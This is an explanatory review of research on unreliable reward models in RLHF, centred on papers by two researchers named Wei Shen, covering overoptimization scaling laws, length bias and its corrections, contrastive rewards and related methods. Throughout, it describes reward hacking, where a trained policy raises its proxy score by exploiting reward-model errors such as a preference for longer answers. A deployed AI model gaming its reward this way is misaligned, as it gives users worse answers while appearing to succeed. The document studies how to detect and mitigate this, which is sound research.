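# Wei Shen's papers on unreliable reward models and reward hacking

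## Reward models, overoptimization and the two authors named Wei Shen

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. People can't judge every answer the model produces in training, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict their judgments, and then train the language model to score well on it. Between 2023 and 2025, several papers under the name Wei Shen argued that the reward model is a flawed substitute for human judgment and that training has to correct for its flaws.

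The name Wei Shen on these papers almost certainly belongs to two different researchers. The papers focus on different flaws in reward models. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) found that reward models favour long answers. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) treated the scores as noisy and subtracted a baseline from them. In *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) discarded responses whose scores fell in an unreliable range. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) selected training prompts that make the scores harder to exploit.

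### The three steps of RLHF

Developers begin with a language model that has only learned to continue text and fine-tune it on good example answers. The resulting supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model already follows instructions reasonably well.

Next comes the reward model. The SFT model produces two responses to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. After collecting many such comparisons, developers take a language model, often a copy of the SFT model, add an output layer that returns a single number, and train it to predict the choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. For a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, it sets the probability of the observed choice at σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training minimizes

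loss = −E[ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) ]

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, and a score is meaningful only relative to other scores for the same prompt.

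In the last step the language model, now called the policy, practises against the reward model. All the Shen papers discussed here use proximal policy optimization (PPO) for this. The algorithm samples responses from the current policy, scores them and makes the high-scoring ones more likely, while clipping each update so that one batch cannot change the policy much. With π for the policy and π₀ for the SFT model, the objective is to maximize

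E[ r(x, y) − η log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ]

The KL distance is the average of the logarithm in the second term over the policy's own responses. It measures how far the policy has moved from the SFT model. It starts at zero and is expressed in nats. The coefficient η sets the size of the penalty for moving away.

One reason for that penalty is that the reward model learned from a limited range of responses. As the policy drifts, it can produce responses whose scores are less reliable, and further optimization then amplifies the error. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) aims to describe this feedback loop theoretically.

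Researchers call the reward model's score the proxy reward, and they call the better score that represents true quality in an experiment the gold reward. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward by exploiting the reward model's errors instead of giving better responses. Overoptimization is the stage of training when the proxy reward still rises but the gold reward falls. Shen and colleagues treat it as a special case of reward hacking in the length-bias paper.

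A riddle in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows the effect on a small scale. The question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and the researchers kept whichever of n sampled answers had the highest proxy reward. With ten samples, the winner was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold score. With a hundred, the winner was an answer about a tornado, and the proxy reward rose to 0.90 while the gold score fell to −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic, though. With 30,000 samples, an answer about potholes won, and its gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's, which suggests that gold scores can be wrong too.

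### Who wrote which paper

The Fudan Shen's homepage lists a master's degree from 2021 to 2024 in Fudan University's natural language processing lab, an internship at ByteDance from 2023 to 2024, and research jobs at two Chinese AI companies, Baichuan and, since 2025, Skywork AI. The length-bias and contrastive-rewards papers both list the Fudan affiliation, and a footnote in the second places the work in the ByteDance internship. A third paper, on estimating the reward model's uncertainty, is very probably by the same Shen, because both supervisors of that internship are among its authors.

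This researcher has described the aim of the work in much the same way for years. In a CV written during the internship, Shen gave its subject as "RLHF with imperfect reward model" and added that vague scores can lead to reward hacking. On the 2026 homepage, Shen is interested in training that stays robust under "noisy, sparse, or gameable feedback".

The second Shen's affiliation is "Independent Researcher" on the policy filtration paper and ByteDance Seed, ByteDance's AI research group, on the prompt-data paper. A profile on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and papers, lists both papers and gives Nanjing University as its owner's organization. The second Shen reports on a personal page having received a 2016 scholarship at Nanjing for ranking first among master's students. The Fudan Shen started a bachelor's degree at Huazhong University of Science and Technology that year.

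Bibliographic records fit this split. dblp, the main computer science bibliography, lists ByteDance, Baidu and Nanjing University as affiliations for *Wei Shen 0005*. That author record includes the policy filtration paper and work going back to 2016, but none of the Fudan papers.

The split between two people is an inference, since it isn't explicit in any of these sources. It is nearly certain for the policy filtration paper. It is slightly less certain for the prompt-data paper, because dblp still lists that paper under *Wei Shen*, a holding page for unassigned work, along with the length-bias and contrastive-rewards papers. However, the Hugging Face profile lists the prompt-data paper as the second Shen's, and the paper's contact address closely resembles the one on the policy filtration paper. Both researchers spent time at ByteDance, which makes them easy to confuse.

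### Measuring overoptimization

All four papers need some account of how much damage a flawed reward model does, and the standard one comes from Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI. They wanted to plot true quality against how far a policy had moved from its starting point. Human judges make that very expensive, since the effects are small and every point on the curve takes many judgments. So the researchers replaced the judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the true quality.

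This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and recorded the proxy and gold scores during optimization.

They did this by two methods. Best-of-n involves no further training of the policy: it samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Its KL distance follows from n alone, as log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO. With d as the square root of the KL distance, and R as the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, these curves fitted the results:

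best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α governs the early gain and β governs how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning have separate coefficients. The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n law using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it held up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning law probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

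Setting the slope to zero gives the peak of each curve. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the gold reward peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals β exp(α/β − 1).

With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold reward in a reinforcement learning run peaks at d = e^1.5, or about 4.5 (a KL distance of 20 nats), where the gain is 1.8. The gain falls to 0.8 by d = 10 (100 nats) and reaches zero just past d = 12. If a somewhat more robust reward model lowers β to 0.35, the peak moves to about 41 nats and the gain there rises to 2.2. Cutting β by an eighth thus roughly doubles the KL distance the policy can move before the gold reward starts to fall. In best-of-n, the same cut would extend that distance by only about 30%, because the location of the peak does not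 depend exponentially on β.

β fell smoothly as the proxy reward models got larger, while α in reinforcement learning hardly changed. More data also helped, though less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance, and training on the same comparisons four times was no better than training on them once.

Gao and colleagues connect the two coefficients with two kinds of error. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting high proxy scores then partly selects for noise, so the gold reward keeps rising but more slowly than the proxy, and half as fast if the noise and the gold reward have equal variance. Gao and colleagues interpret the shortfall in α as this kind of error. They attribute the downturn mainly to β and the reward model's failures outside its training data. For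 example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy still rewards length after it has stopped helping. The distinction matters for judging the Shen papers because some describe the reward model's errors as noise and others as bias. Correcting for independent, normally distributed noise could recover some of the lost gain without preventing the downturn.

In a comparison of just two policy sizes, the larger policy did not exploit the proxy any faster. The policy with 6 billion parameters started out better and gained less from optimization than the one with 1.2 billion. But its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same.

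The finding on the KL penalty is more awkward for ordinary RLHF practice. When the researchers varied the penalty, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. At a given distance, a penalty raised the proxy reward but did not measurably improve the gold reward, so it had much the same effect as stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings, and PPO's own limits on each update already slow the policy's movement.

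*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly argues that KL control limits the damage a bad proxy can do but does not repair the proxy. It also notes that some recent large-scale training succeeds without an explicit penalty, including runs that use rule-based rewards instead of a learned model. If that argument about KL control is right, the corrections in the Shen papers address flaws in the proxy that the standard penalty does not fix.

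Another remedy is to collect fresh human comparisons and retrain the reward model during training. The reinforcement learning law gives a rough estimate of how much this helps. Suppose training covers a distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, and that α and β stay the same and the distances add up. The total gain is then d(α − β log d + β log k), which is βd log k more than with a single reward model. The early losses in α remain. Gao and colleagues did not test this experimentally, and the formula must fail when the stages become very short.

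Using a gold reward model in place of human judges weakens the design, as its authors acknowledge. The gold model may share errors with the proxies, which have the same architecture and learn from its labels, and shared errors would not show up as overoptimization. The experiment also does not measure the difference between what human judges choose and what they actually want.

### How far a policy can go on a given amount of data

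Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons without finding a clean law for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, have since derived one. They imagine a large stock of possible responses, each with a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a random fraction p of the stock relevant. The policy learns from M comparisons and may move at most K nats from a base policy that has no information about the rewards. Its expected gain then satisfies

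gain ≤ σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The proof bounds the gain by the lower of two limits. First, a policy that moves only K nats can gain at most σ√(2K), however much information is available. Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt, and the data contain no information about the other responses. The best of 2pM normal draws lies roughly σ√(2 log(2pM)) above the average. Aouad and colleagues also construct cases, with exact and with noisy labels, that reach the same order of gain.

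So the KL budget should grow slowly, with the logarithm of pM. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 extra nats. Since nobody knows p for a real dataset, the theorem gives the budget's growth rate but not the value to use in training.

The theorem proves that no more gold reward can be gained beyond log(pM), up to a constant factor, but not that the gold reward must start to fall there. In the cases constructed to match the bound, the proxy is the best possible estimate given the data, and the gain levels off. The evidence for an actual decline is still experimental, and it concerns proxies that are worse than this best estimate.

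To test the law, Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on them. They recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach with each proxy. For the smallest proxy, growth with √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M explained 99.0%, which was statistically indistinguishable from √(log M), but with the larger proxies and noiseless labels, the tests favoured √(log M). The fit held even though the gold rewards in four sample prompts were visibly skewed rather than normal. The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that approximates reinforcement learning. The law has not yet been tested with human preferences or actual policy training, the conditions under which most RLHF takes place.

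## Length bias: when the reward model mistakes long answers for good ones

A reward model's preference for long answers is a systematic bias, so a policy can exploit it just by writing more. In the 2023 length-bias paper, Shen and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset, a collection of human comparisons between chatbot responses. They used it to score 4,000 responses from a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model and plotted the scores against the logarithm of response length. Longer responses clearly tended to score higher.

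### How length becomes a shortcut

Annotators usually have instructions to choose the more informative response, as *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) points out, and informative responses tend to be longer. Shen and colleagues therefore describe length as a confounder. It correlates with quality in the training data, and annotators may also favour it for its own sake. A reward model can then predict many human choices from length alone. This shortcut also works on test data from the same source, so high test accuracy doesn't rule it out. It fails during PPO, when the policy begins to write longer responses that are no more useful.

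*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses rm-static, a version of the HH data that also appears in the Fudan experiments. People preferred the longer response in 58% of its test pairs, so a rule that always picks the longer response would be right 58% of the time.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, October 2023) also found length bias on three datasets other than HH: WebGPT (answers to general questions, with human labels), Stack (answers to technical questions, ranked by upvotes) and RLCD (dialogues with synthetic labels). Among eight responses to the same prompt, the average correlation between length and score was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. To find out how much of PPO's reward gain came from length, the researchers grouped responses by length in 20-token ranges and measured how much the reward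 rose within each group. Gains within groups made up 2% of the total on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where the SFT model's answers were already close to the length limit.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, simulated annotators preferred the resulting policy to the SFT model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for PPO with the learned reward model. Any length bias in the annotators can't fully explain this result, because the longest of eight SFT responses won only 48% of comparisons, even though those responses were longer than the length-trained policy's. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive padding, so the policy had to become more descriptive to gain length.

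An imbalance in the labels probably explains only part of the bias, which complicates the confounder account. Removing pairs from RLCD until longer and shorter responses won equally often only lowered the correlation between score and length from 0.67 to 0.62. On WebGPT, balancing eliminated the correlation but reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance. The reward models learned little from most pairs, and their most confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favored the longer response.

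### Product of experts

Shen and colleagues try to isolate length bias by training a separate model to capture it. Their method adapts product of experts, a technique that combines models by multiplying their probabilities. The main expert is a 7-billion-parameter reward model that starts from the SFT model, and the bias expert is a 560-million-parameter model that starts from an ordinary pretrained network. The researchers add random noise to the bias expert's token embeddings, the vectors that represent its input text. The noise obscures the text's meaning but doesn't change the number of tokens. Both experts train together on the same human choices. The researchers discard the bias expert before PPO, so the policy trains only on the main expert's scores.

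The reason this can work is easiest to see in terms of score differences. Let m be the main expert's score for the preferred response minus its score for the rejected one, and let b be the same difference for the bias expert. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the joint loss in a form equivalent to

loss = −E[ log σ( m + b ) ]

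Adding the differences inside the sigmoid multiplies the two experts' odds, which is why the method is called a "product" of experts. For each pair, training pushes m upwards with a weight of 1 − σ(m + b). Before the main expert has learned anything, m = 0, and the weight would be 0.50 if it were training alone. If the bias expert already favours the right response by 2 points, the weight falls to 0.12, and if it favours the wrong response by 2 points, the weight rises to 0.88. The main expert therefore learns mostly from pairs that the bias expert gets wrong.

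In an ideal case, this removes the incentive to learn length. For example, if a bias expert can only tell which response is longer, and the longer one wins 58% of the time, its best estimate gives the longer response a lead of log(0.58/0.42), or about 0.32. Each pair that the longer response won then has a weight of 0.42, and each pair that it lost has a weight of 0.58. Since 58% × 0.42 equals 42% × 0.58, the pressures on the main expert to favour longer and shorter responses cancel.

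The loss depends only on the sum m + b, so moving part of the preference for length from one expert to the other doesn't change it. Nothing in the loss therefore determines which expert learns that preference. The bias expert could also learn something useful about quality, which would be lost when the researchers discard that expert. They rely on the noise, the smaller model and a higher learning rate to prevent this, because earlier research suggests that small models with high learning rates tend to learn simple patterns. The bias expert's learning rate is supposed to be about three times the main expert's, but in the listed settings it is only 1.6 times as high.

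Another problem is that the printed formula adds the logarithms of the two experts' scores and then applies a softmax. Reward-model scores can be negative, and negative numbers have no real logarithm. The formula makes sense if its inputs are the exponentials of the scores, which gives the additive version above, but it's unclear which version the experiments used.

### What the experiments found

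The clearest results are for Alpaca, a LLaMA language model fine-tuned to follow instructions. Shen and colleagues ran PPO with different reward models and rescored the resulting policies' responses to HH prompts. Scores are comparable only within a column.

| Alpaca policy | Average length | Score from ordinary LLaMA reward model | Score from debiased LLaMA reward model | Score from GPT-J reward model |
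|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SFT model | 513 | 1.557 | 2.152 | 0.191 |
| PPO with ordinary reward model | 689 | 2.052 | 2.882 | 0.241 |
| PPO with product-of-experts fix | 586 | 2.041 | 2.850 | 0.221 |
| PPO with bias expert only | 684 | 1.948 | 2.930 | 0.148 |

The lengths are presumably in characters, since the researchers capped responses at 512 tokens. The fix removed about 59% of the growth in length with very little loss of reward. Shen and colleagues describe its reward as higher, but four of their five reward models scored it slightly below ordinary PPO on these prompts. The other policies' responses grew less under ordinary PPO. LLaMA's went from 468 to 503, compared with 485 under the fix, and BLOOMZ's went from 502 to 513, compared with 507.

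Human annotators gave the Alpaca policy with the fix a win rate of 57.5% over ordinary PPO, with ties counting as half a win, and GPT-4 gave it 59.6%. Its human win rate over the SFT model was lower, at 54.2%, so ordinary PPO may have made the answers slightly worse than the SFT model's. That would fit overoptimization, but the differences are small and the researchers acknowledge that they evaluated only a limited number of samples.

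The rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.39 to 0.24 for the BLOOMZ reward model, but only from 0.26 to 0.24 for LLaMA and from 0.18 to 0.14 for Alpaca. These correlations are weaker than the ones Singhal and colleagues found. One likely reason is that they appear to be calculated across responses to different prompts, whose scores are not comparable. They are also poor predictors of how much PPO lengthens responses. Ordinary training lengthened Alpaca's responses most and BLOOMZ's least, the reverse of the order expected from the correlations.

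Shen and colleagues say that their method reduces length bias but may not eliminate it. They tested it on two datasets and don't know whether the same bias exists in larger ones.

### Whether the bias expert learned only length

Shen and colleagues also make the larger claim that the method separates length from what people actually want. They support it partly with the reward model's accuracy, which rose from 66.9% to 67.5% for BLOOMZ. On a test set the size of rm-static's, about 5,000 pairs, each figure has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the gain may well be due to chance. The labels in the results table also seem wrong, because the rows that apparently add the two parts of the method are marked "w/o".

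The bias expert's accuracy was 66.6%, almost as high as the main expert's. A rule based only on length would reach about 58% on rm-static, so this bias expert very probably learned much more than length. But it may not have been the small model the method is meant to use. In a separate comparison of sizes, the bias expert reached 56.4% with 560 million parameters and 66.7% with 7.1 billion. The smaller model's accuracy is consistent with having learned mainly length, but accuracy alone can't establish that.

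The policy trained only on the bias expert provides better evidence, some of it favourable. Its responses were almost as long as those from ordinary PPO, and the GPT-J reward model scored them below the SFT model's, as one would expect if the bias expert mainly rewarded length. But the debiased LLaMA reward model gave these responses 2.930, more than the 2.850 it gave those from the policy trained with the fix. On rm-static prompts the gap was wider, 3.845 against 3.428. This suggests that the two experts were not cleanly separated, because either the main expert still rewarded the bias it was meant to lose or the bias expert had also learned to reward some genuine quality.

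A more direct test is to measure accuracy separately on pairs where people preferred the longer response and pairs where they preferred the shorter one. Zhao and colleagues did this for their debiasing method, using a reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B. Before the correction, the model was right on 80.7% of pairs where the longer response was preferred and 56.9% of pairs where the shorter one was. Afterwards the figures were 73.6% and 65.7%, while overall accuracy fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.8%. Shen and colleagues report only overall accuracy, which a successful correction can lower because length helps predict the labels. The small rise in the Fudan experiment is therefore weak evidence either way.

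### Length and overoptimization

A reward model with no length bias could still have other errors for a policy to exploit. To show that a correction delays overoptimization, researchers would need to plot gold reward against KL distance with and without the correction, as Gao and colleagues did for reward models of different sizes. Shen and colleagues compare finished policies but don't plot this curve. Their training curves show answer length rising throughout ordinary PPO and levelling off with the correction, while the proxy reward increases in both cases.

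Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested this more closely in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model, to teach a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4's judgments served as the gold reward. With and without a length correction, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL distance grew. The correction changed the trade-off between win rate and KL distance, but it did not reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse. At low KL distances, the corrected model did worse than the uncorrected one.

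This experiment used a different algorithm and a length penalty instead of a second expert, so it doesn't refute the Fudan method. But it gives reason to doubt that removing length bias will prevent the decline in quality. Rafailov and colleagues also found that length explained more of the implicit reward in smaller models, which lends some support to using a small model to capture length bias.

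Shen and colleagues ran a summarization test of their own, apparently with ordinary PPO. When they removed the KL penalty, the average summary length grew from 51 to 220 and the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, fell from 58% to 42%. The two win rates add up to 100%, so GPT-4 may have compared the two policies' summaries directly.

This result is compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty brought no measurable gain in gold reward at the same KL distance, because the Fudan test didn't compare policies at equal distances. Without a penalty, a policy can move much further in the same number of training steps, and the one that wrote 220-unit summaries had probably passed the point where quality peaks. Stopping it earlier might have worked as well as the penalty.

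### Later methods

*ODIN* (Chen et al., 2024) keeps the disposable length component but defines it more explicitly. It puts two output layers on one reward model, trains one to correlate with length and the other not to, and discards the length layer before reinforcement learning. Because the training objective measures length directly, ODIN does not rely on noise and model size to determine which part learns the length bias.

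In a 2026 ACL paper, Zhao and colleagues argue that ODIN and simple length penalties wrongly assume a linear relationship between length and reward. Their method, FiMi-RM, first trains an ordinary reward model, then fits a small network that predicts its score from length alone. The last stage alternates between training the two models, and the reward model learns to predict human choices while reducing the correlation between its scores and the fitted curve. The curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened or dipped slightly.

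With best-of-8 sampling on Qwen2.5-7B, FiMi-RM had a win rate of 72.6% over the SFT model after a statistical adjustment for length, compared with 71.4% for ODIN and 68.3% for the ordinary reward model. FiMi-RM still reached 71.7% when the researchers replaced the curve with a straight line, so most of the improvement did not depend on modelling the bend. In one reinforcement learning test using the GRPO algorithm, the adjusted win rate was 67.4% with FiMi-RM and 58.8% with the ordinary reward model.

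*Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, by Cai, Zhu and colleagues (ICLR 2026), adds a reversed version of the usual Bradley-Terry comparison. It pairs one response with two prompts, the original and a version that includes a length requirement. The prompt with the requirement should get the higher score if the response meets it, and the original should if the response doesn't. The reward model learns from this to treat length as something a user can ask for. It outperformed ODIN and a data-augmentation method that Singhal and colleagues had tested.

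Wang and colleagues studied a related bias towards response formats. The Bradley-Terry loss ignores any constant added to all of a prompt's scores, and they argue that this arbitrary constant can become tied to the format typical of that prompt's responses. In one example, a prompt asked for an advertising phrase about healthy eating, but an ordinary reward model scored a technology article above an advertisement. To correct the bias, they predict the average score from the prompt and subtract it. Subtracting the same number from every response's score cannot change the ranking, so the corrected ranking in this example must come from the extra term the method adds to training. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, the format correction alone scored 2.98, below ordinary RLHF's 3.09, while a version that also corrected for length scored 3.67.

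These three later papers all compare their methods with ODIN. None uses product of experts as a baseline, so they provide no direct evidence of how well the Fudan method performs against newer ones.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that length bias still appears in recent reward models and cites evidence that existing corrections often go too far. It aims only to keep length from affecting the score when two answers are equally correct, rather than to make all scores independent of length. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee similarly generate pairs of responses designed to separate content from verbosity. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people may genuinely prefer some longer answers, especially when a question calls for detail or supporting evidence. A reward model that ignored length completely could score those answers too low.

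## Noisy rewards: subtracting a baseline and measuring uncertainty

Length bias pushes scores in a known direction, so researchers can look for it. Other errors seem more like noise. Annotators make mistakes, and reward models trained on the same data disagree with each other. Shen and colleagues, in their March 2024 paper on contrastive rewards, try to make training less sensitive to such errors by comparing each response with what the SFT model would have written.

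### How contrastive rewards work

Before reinforcement learning starts, the researchers sample k responses from the SFT model for every training prompt and score them with the reward model. During PPO, they subtract the average of these scores from the score of each new response:

contrastive reward = r(x, y) − (1/k) Σ r(x, yⱼ)

Suppose five SFT responses to a prompt score 2.1, 1.6, 2.4, 1.9 and 2.0, which average 2.0. A new response that scores 2.6 then gets a reward of 0.6. On another prompt, the SFT responses average 4.0, so a new response that scores 3.7 gets −0.3. The second response's raw score is 1.1 points higher, but raw scores are only comparable within a prompt, and this response is worse than the SFT model's usual answer.

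Subtracting the baseline makes the rewards smaller, which has much the same effect as lowering the learning rate. To compensate, Shen and colleagues multiply the contrastive reward by λ, the running mean of the raw reward divided by the running mean of the contrastive reward. This step is flawed because adding a constant to every raw score changes λ but not the reward model's preferences or the contrastive rewards. For example, if the two means were 1 and 0.5, adding 10 to every raw score would raise λ from 2 to 22. The ratio is also unstable at the start of training, when the policy is still the SFT model and the contrastive reward averages about zero.

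### What subtraction does to noise

The paper analyses a simplified case in which a response is either good (1) or bad (0) and the reward model sometimes gets it wrong. Let c₀ be the chance that a bad response scores 1, and c₁ the chance that a good response scores 0. If the policy's responses to a prompt are good with probability p, their expected score is

p(1 − c₁) + (1 − p)c₀ = c₀ + (1 − c₀ − c₁)p

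The same formula holds for the SFT model, with q in place of p. Subtracting one from the other gives

expected difference = (1 − c₀ − c₁)(p − q)

With c₀ = 0.2, c₁ = 0.1, p = 0.8 and q = 0.6, the expected scores are 0.76 and 0.62. Noise has shrunk the difference between them by 30%, from 0.20 to 0.14. Subtracting the baseline only removes the constant c₀. It doesn't cause noisy prompts to count for less, because the factor (1 − c₀ − c₁) already multiplies p before the subtraction.

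Theorem 3.1 in the paper has a different formula:

(1 − c₀ − c₁) · Pr(the two scores differ) · (2 Pr(the policy's response is good) − 1)

This formula can't be right in general. If there is no noise and both models independently give good responses 80% of the time, the true difference is zero. The scores differ with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, so the formula gives 0.32 × 0.6 = 0.192.

The proof in the appendix relies on an assumption missing from the theorem, that the two scores are equally likely to agree whether the policy's response is really good or bad. This fails in the example, where the scores agree 80% of the time when the policy's response is good and 20% of the time when it is bad. For independently drawn responses, the assumption holds only if the baseline scores 1 exactly half the time (or if c₀ + c₁ = 1, when the scores contain no information). The proof also swaps c₀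 and c₁ in two places, so even with the extra assumption, the result generally holds only if the two error rates are equal.

Shen and colleagues use the theorem to argue that contrastive rewards encourage answers that differ from the baseline and that they give less weight to difficult prompts. Those claims come from the second and third factors of the formula, which don't appear in the corrected expression.

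### What a baseline cannot change

The baseline is a single number for each prompt, so subtracting it can't change the ranking of responses to that prompt. If an honest answer scores 2 and a hacked one scores 3, subtracting 1.5 leaves them at 0.5 and 1.5. The best policy under the KL-penalized objective also stays the same, because it gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/η), and a constant added to r cancels when the probabilities are normalized. Multiplying the reward by λ does change the best policy, because it has the same effect as dividing the KL penalty by λ.

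Subtracting a contrastive baseline can make training less erratic. PPO already has a baseline, the critic, a network trained alongside the policy to predict the reward a response will earn. PPO reinforces a response according to how far its reward exceeds that prediction. Leaving aside discounting, a perfect critic would make the contrastive baseline redundant, since its predictions would fall by exactly the amount subtracted. But real critics are imperfect, and the subtraction leaves them less to learn by removing differences in reward between prompts.

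GRPO has no critic. For each prompt, it samples a group of responses from the current policy, subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* that any linear change to the scores cancels in this calculation. Contrastive rewards would therefore have no effect in GRPO, with or without a positive λ. The group mean rises as the policy improves, while the contrastive baseline stays at the SFT model's level.

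### Results against ordinary PPO

The main experiments used Llama 7B on three datasets: Anthropic's HH data, OpenAI's summaries of Reddit posts and a safety dataset from Peking University (PKU). GPT-4 judged each pair of responses twice, once in each order, and three annotators voted whenever its two verdicts differed or it declared a tie. On harmlessness, contrastive rewards won 32.4% of comparisons with ordinary PPO and lost 14.7%. With about 100 prompts, that is roughly 33 wins against 15 losses, a lead unlikely to be due to chance. On the PKU data, the lead was much narrower, at 36.7% against 30.6%.

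The helpfulness result is less certain because the paper reports it twice with different numbers. The main results table gives 58% wins and 35% losses, the same figures it lists for summaries against DPO, so this is probably a copying error. The table on sample counts gives 48.0% wins and 29.5% losses. Its header puts losses before ties, but the printed differences show that the HH rows list ties before losses.

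This second table also shows the effect of k. Net wins are wins minus losses against PPO, in percentage points. UltraRM is an outside reward model that Shen and colleagues used as a judge.

| SFT responses per prompt (k) | Net wins, harmlessness | Net wins, helpfulness | UltraRM win rate, HH | UltraRM win rate, summaries | UltraRM win rate, PKU |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 15.7 | 2.9 | 49.2% | 74.0% | 51.4% |
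| 3 | 11.7 | 14.7 | 52.4% | 81.0% | 51.4% |
| 5 | 17.7 | 18.5 | 54.4% | 80.0% | 51.8% |

More samples helped most clearly on helpfulness. The human-assisted figures for summaries are hard to use because they imply net losses at k = 1 and k = 3 if read in the same order as the HH rows, but the paper reports gains.

The outside judges also give conflicting results for ordinary PPO. On the HH data, UltraRM preferred the contrastive policy to the SFT model 74.8% of the time and to PPO only 54.4% of the time. PairRM, another reward model trained on the same preference dataset, preferred the contrastive policy to the SFT model 71.8% of the time and to PPO 77.2% of the time, which suggests that PPO may have made the SFT model worse.

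On MT-Bench, a Mistral 7B policy trained with contrastive rewards scored 6.90, about the same as the 6.88 for ordinary PPO. But across three styles of prompt designed to elicit dangerous answers, the average attack success rate fell from 0.116 to 0.043. Most of the improvement came from prompts that embed the request in a conversation, where the rate fell from 0.239 to 0.101.

These results suggest that the method helps, but they don't show that it delays overoptimization, since the paper doesn't plot gold reward against KL distance. Shen and colleagues also found that PPO worked better without the usual step of dividing rewards by their running standard deviation. It's unclear whether the PPO baseline kept that step, so some of the gain may come from the difference in scaling.

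### Limiting the reward for a large lead

Fu and colleagues later tested a nonlinear version of the idea, called Preference As Reward (PAR). It passes the difference between a response's score and a reference response's score through the sigmoid function, then averages over the references. With a single reference, a response one point ahead gets a reward of 0.73, three points ahead gets 0.95, and six points ahead gets 0.998. PAR still ranks a hacked answer above an honest one if the reward model does, but it adds very little reward for extending a large lead. Under contrastive rewards, going from three points ahead to six adds as much reward as going from zero to three.

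They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO and compared the resulting models with the SFT model on AlpacaEval 2.0, using DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The win rates below are adjusted for length.

| Method | After one epoch | Best checkpoint |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Scores standardized by running mean and deviation | 0.03% | 69.9% |
| Scores rescaled to between 0 and 1 | 67.0% | 69.0% |
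| Averaged weights of several reward models (WARM) | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

PAR kept the policy from collapsing later in training, but its best policy was no better than ordinary PPO's. It still held up after two epochs, when rescaling and WARM failed. This gives developers more time to stop training before quality falls, which helps because they often can't tell when quality has peaked. The KL penalty in these runs was very small, and raising it also reduced the hacking.

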